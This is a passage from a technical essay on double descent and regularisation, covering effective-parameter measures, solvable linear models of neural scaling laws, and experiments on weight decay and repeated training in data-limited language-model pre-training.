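Ordinary least squares has exactly d effective parameters when the average is taken over the training inputs, but the number can be much larger or smaller on new inputs. All three double descent curves take roughly the textbook U shape when plotted against the number of effective parameters on new inputs.

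For isotropic features, the measure is n times the noise multiplier from the variance formulas. The running example then gives these values:

| Features used, d | Effective parameters, no penalty | Test error, no penalty | Effective parameters, tuned | Test error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 102 | 2.27 | 1.4 | 1.23 |
| 100 | unbounded | unbounded | 3.0 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 101 | 1.76 | 6.7 | 1.16 |
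| 400 | 33 | 1.08 | 17 | 1.06 |

Without a penalty, the models with 50 and 200 features have almost the same effective number of parameters, and the model with 400 has a third as many. When error is plotted against this effective number, the curve moves right as features are added, then turns back to the left at a lower error, because the larger models omit less signal. With a tuned penalty, the effective number rises steadily while the error falls, so the curve does not turn back.

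The table also shows a weakness in the argument. The effective number is the variance divided by s² and multiplied by n, so the new axis already contains part of the error, and a tendency for error to be high where this number is high is to be expected. The new axis also does not show what will happen if someone enlarges the model. Its advantage is that it can be computed without test responses. Curth and colleagues used it to choose between boosted models that all fit their training data exactly, with encouraging results.

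They also suggest another reason why statisticians did not see double descent earlier. Older work often measured error on the original inputs with fresh noise in the responses. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the old response at each input, so its expected squared error against a fresh response is 2σ², whatever the size of the model. So a second descent past the threshold can appear only when error is measured on new inputs.

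Curth and colleagues limit their conclusions to methods other than deep learning. It is still an open question whether neural networks also combine separate ways of adding complexity.

### What solvable models of scaling laws predict

Physicists have built linear models that are simple enough to solve but still reproduce the scaling laws seen in large networks. Maloney and colleagues introduced one and solved it without a ridge penalty. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (Zhang, 2024) extended the solution to any ridge penalty. This Zhang is a physicist who was not involved in the random-label experiments.

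In this model, the i-th of p hidden features has variance proportional to i⁻⁽¹⁺ᵅ⁾, with α above zero. The response is a noise-free linear function of all p features, with random coefficients. The regression uses d random combinations of the hidden features and n training examples, with p much larger than both d and n. Without a penalty, test error still grows without limit as d approaches n, because the signal that the combinations miss acts as noise.

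With the tuned penalty, test error is roughly proportional to

(1/d + 1/n)ᵅ

The tuned error falls steadily as the model grows, then levels off once the amount of data becomes the main limit. For α = 1, Zhang's approximate formulas give the tuned error, as a multiple of the error with unlimited features, as 1 + n/d. Without a penalty, the multiple is (n/d)/(1 − d/n) below the threshold and 1/(1 − n/d) above it.

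| Features per example, d/n | Test error, no penalty | Test error, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | unbounded | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Tuning the penalty removes the peak but cuts the error by only about 1% when there are ten features per example. Here regularisation explains why there is no peak, while the amount of data and how variance is spread across the features explain why the error is low in very large models. Zhang's plots for 400 examples and 6,000 hidden features are consistent with this. A penalty 100 times too small raises the error seriously only near d = n, while one 100 times too large raises it at every size.

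The tuned penalty follows its own scaling law, roughly proportional to (1/d + 1/n)ᵅ⁻¹. It is nearly constant when α = 1. When α is larger, it falls as the model grows, then levels off once the amount of data becomes the limiting factor. Zhang suggests that if real networks behave similarly, developers could predict the best penalty for a larger model without having to search for it again.

Maloney and colleagues also find that, with some regularisation, it is best to increase features and examples in equal proportion. The computation needed to train a network is roughly proportional to d × n, and for a fixed value of that product, the sum 1/d + 1/n in the tuned formula is smallest when d = n. Without a penalty, d = n is the worst choice, so in this model regularisation allows the most efficient use of computing power.

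These models are linear and do not learn features. The simple formulas also assume noise-free responses, which matters for the comparison with language models below.

### Language models far from an exact fit

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), a common guideline recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, and developers who want small, cheap models use up to 2,000. Most of these tokens are usually new data rather than repeats. A model trained this way cannot come close to fitting its training data exactly.

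Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, argues that regularisation is no longer the main route to better predictions. He writes test error as training error plus the gap between the two. An image classifier that fits its training set perfectly has only the gap left to reduce, and regularisation reduces it. In his language-model experiments, there was no visible gap, as test loss stayed within the fluctuations of training loss even when he increased model size 500-fold and computing power 250,000-fold. On this view, the language models don't overfit because they are still on the first descent.

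Xiao compared the effect of a squared-length penalty in the two settings. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the penalty raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4% and lowered training accuracy from 85.6% to 80.7%. Ridge regression likewise fits the training data less closely in order to predict new data better.

He then trained four language models with 151 million parameters:

| Regularisation | Final test loss |
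|---|---|
| None | 2.980 |
| Squared-length penalty | 2.975 |
| Weight decay | 2.952 |
| Both | 2.983 |

The penalty alone made almost no difference, while weight decay alone helped. The two differ here because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's gradient, including the part that comes from the penalty, whereas weight decay shrinks the weights directly. There was no gap between training and test loss, so weight decay must have helped by improving the fit to the training data. Xiao notes that this agrees with Andriushchenko and colleagues' earlier finding that weight decay does not act as a conventional regulariser in language models.

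He reports a similar result for implicit regularisation. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was close to the highest rate at which training stayed stable, and networks trained at higher rates predicted better even though all of them fitted the training set. For language models, the best rate was far below the highest stable rate. This counts against explanations of language models' success that rely on the noise in stochastic gradient descent.

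The weakness of Xiao's explanation is that it depends on a plentiful supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pre-training, the main training phase, grows fourfold. Xiao restricts his claim to models with more data than they can fit, so a shortage would not refute it, but it would put language models back in the situation where the other explanations apply.

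### Repeated training on limited text

Kim and colleagues created such a shortage deliberately. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with many passes over the data and no limit on computing power. The models had between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, so the largest had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the ratio in the usual guideline.

They first kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for each model size. Test loss rose with too many passes, and also with too many parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. When they fixed the number of passes at four, training loss fell with model size but test loss still rose, as one would expect from overfitting.

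They then tuned weight decay as well, and test loss fell at every step up in size.

| Parameters | Parameters per token | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 3.2 | 8 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay was over 30 times the usual value. With the usual weight decay, the best loss at any model size was 3.75, while a tuned 300-million-parameter model reached 3.57. The tuned losses closely followed a power law that levels off at 3.43. A drop from 3.75 to 3.43 would raise the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 38%.

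Kim and colleagues had to repeat the tuning at each model size. When they used the smallest model's best weight decay, 0.8, for every model, loss no longer fell steadily as size increased. When they fixed the number of passes over the data at the smallest model's best value, the improvement levelled off much sooner. This need for retuning matches the linear theorems on tuned ridge.

This strongly supports the view that regularisation and tuning determine whether larger models do better when data are scarce. It is weaker evidence about double descent. With the usual weight decay, loss fell and then rose as models grew, but the experiment tested only four sizes, so it does not show whether a still larger model would have improved again.

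The rise was also small. The models with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters were within about 0.02 of each other at all four amounts of data tested, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, with the smaller one slightly ahead each time. Part of the difference may come from their shapes, since the larger model had 16 layers and the smaller one 24. The difference persisted with eight times as much data, when overfitting should have been milder, which also suggests that shape played a part. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but do not think it serious, because tuned weight decay put the larger model ahead despite its shape. The large improvement from tuning is much better established than the small rise without it.

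The solvable model would not have predicted such a large improvement at seven parameters per token, but its responses are noise-free. In text, many different words can follow the same passage, so the next word is not fully predictable. Kim and colleagues estimate from how loss fell with more data that a loss of between 1.89 and 1.96 would remain even with unlimited text. A model that repeatedly sees one continuation of each passage can memorise which word happened to come next, and that is noise in the sense of the linear theory. This is probably why regularisation mattered so much more here.

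The results also qualify Kasy's view that adding computing power without new data is not worthwhile. The loss had a lower limit, as he expected, but that limit depended on the method. Kim and colleagues also trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models increased. The usual method would need about five times as much text to match that. The best models to average were trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay. Each overfitted more on its own, but averaging cancelled much of the resulting variance, some of which the penalty would otherwise have reduced.

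### Regularisation or easier optimisation

Weight decay could have helped these models by making training more effective, which is the reason Xiao gives. Kim and colleagues found that loss fell much more slowly at first with strong weight decay than with weak decay, then dropped quickly near the end of training and ended lower. Ridge regression has a single solution that does not depend on the course of training, so the linear theory cannot explain this part of the effect.

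The best weight decay values nevertheless follow a pattern that looks like regularisation. They rose with the number of parameters, fell with the number of tokens, and stayed near 0.8 when the two grew in proportion. Isotropic ridge regression behaves the same way if the model includes every relevant feature and the total signal is fixed, because the tuned penalty per example, λ*/n, then depends on size and data only through the ratio d/n. (In the running example, by contrast, the tuned penalty falls as the model grows.) The resemblance is suggestive, but weight decay under AdamW is not a ridge penalty. More tokens also mean more training steps, each of which shrinks the weights, and this alone might explain why the best value falls with more data.

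In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues eased the shortage of text by training new 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens mixed with billions of tokens that earlier models had generated. The best weight decay returned to 0.1, from 1.6 without the generated text. If strong decay had mainly made models of this size easier to train, there would be little reason for the best value to drop so far. Regularisation explains the drop more naturally, because a model trained on much more varied text has less opportunity to memorise the original.

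But scarce data did not always call for strong weight decay. Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing three-billion-parameter language model on four billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeated passes over the text and averaging several models both improved answers to mathematics problems, but weight decay did not help.
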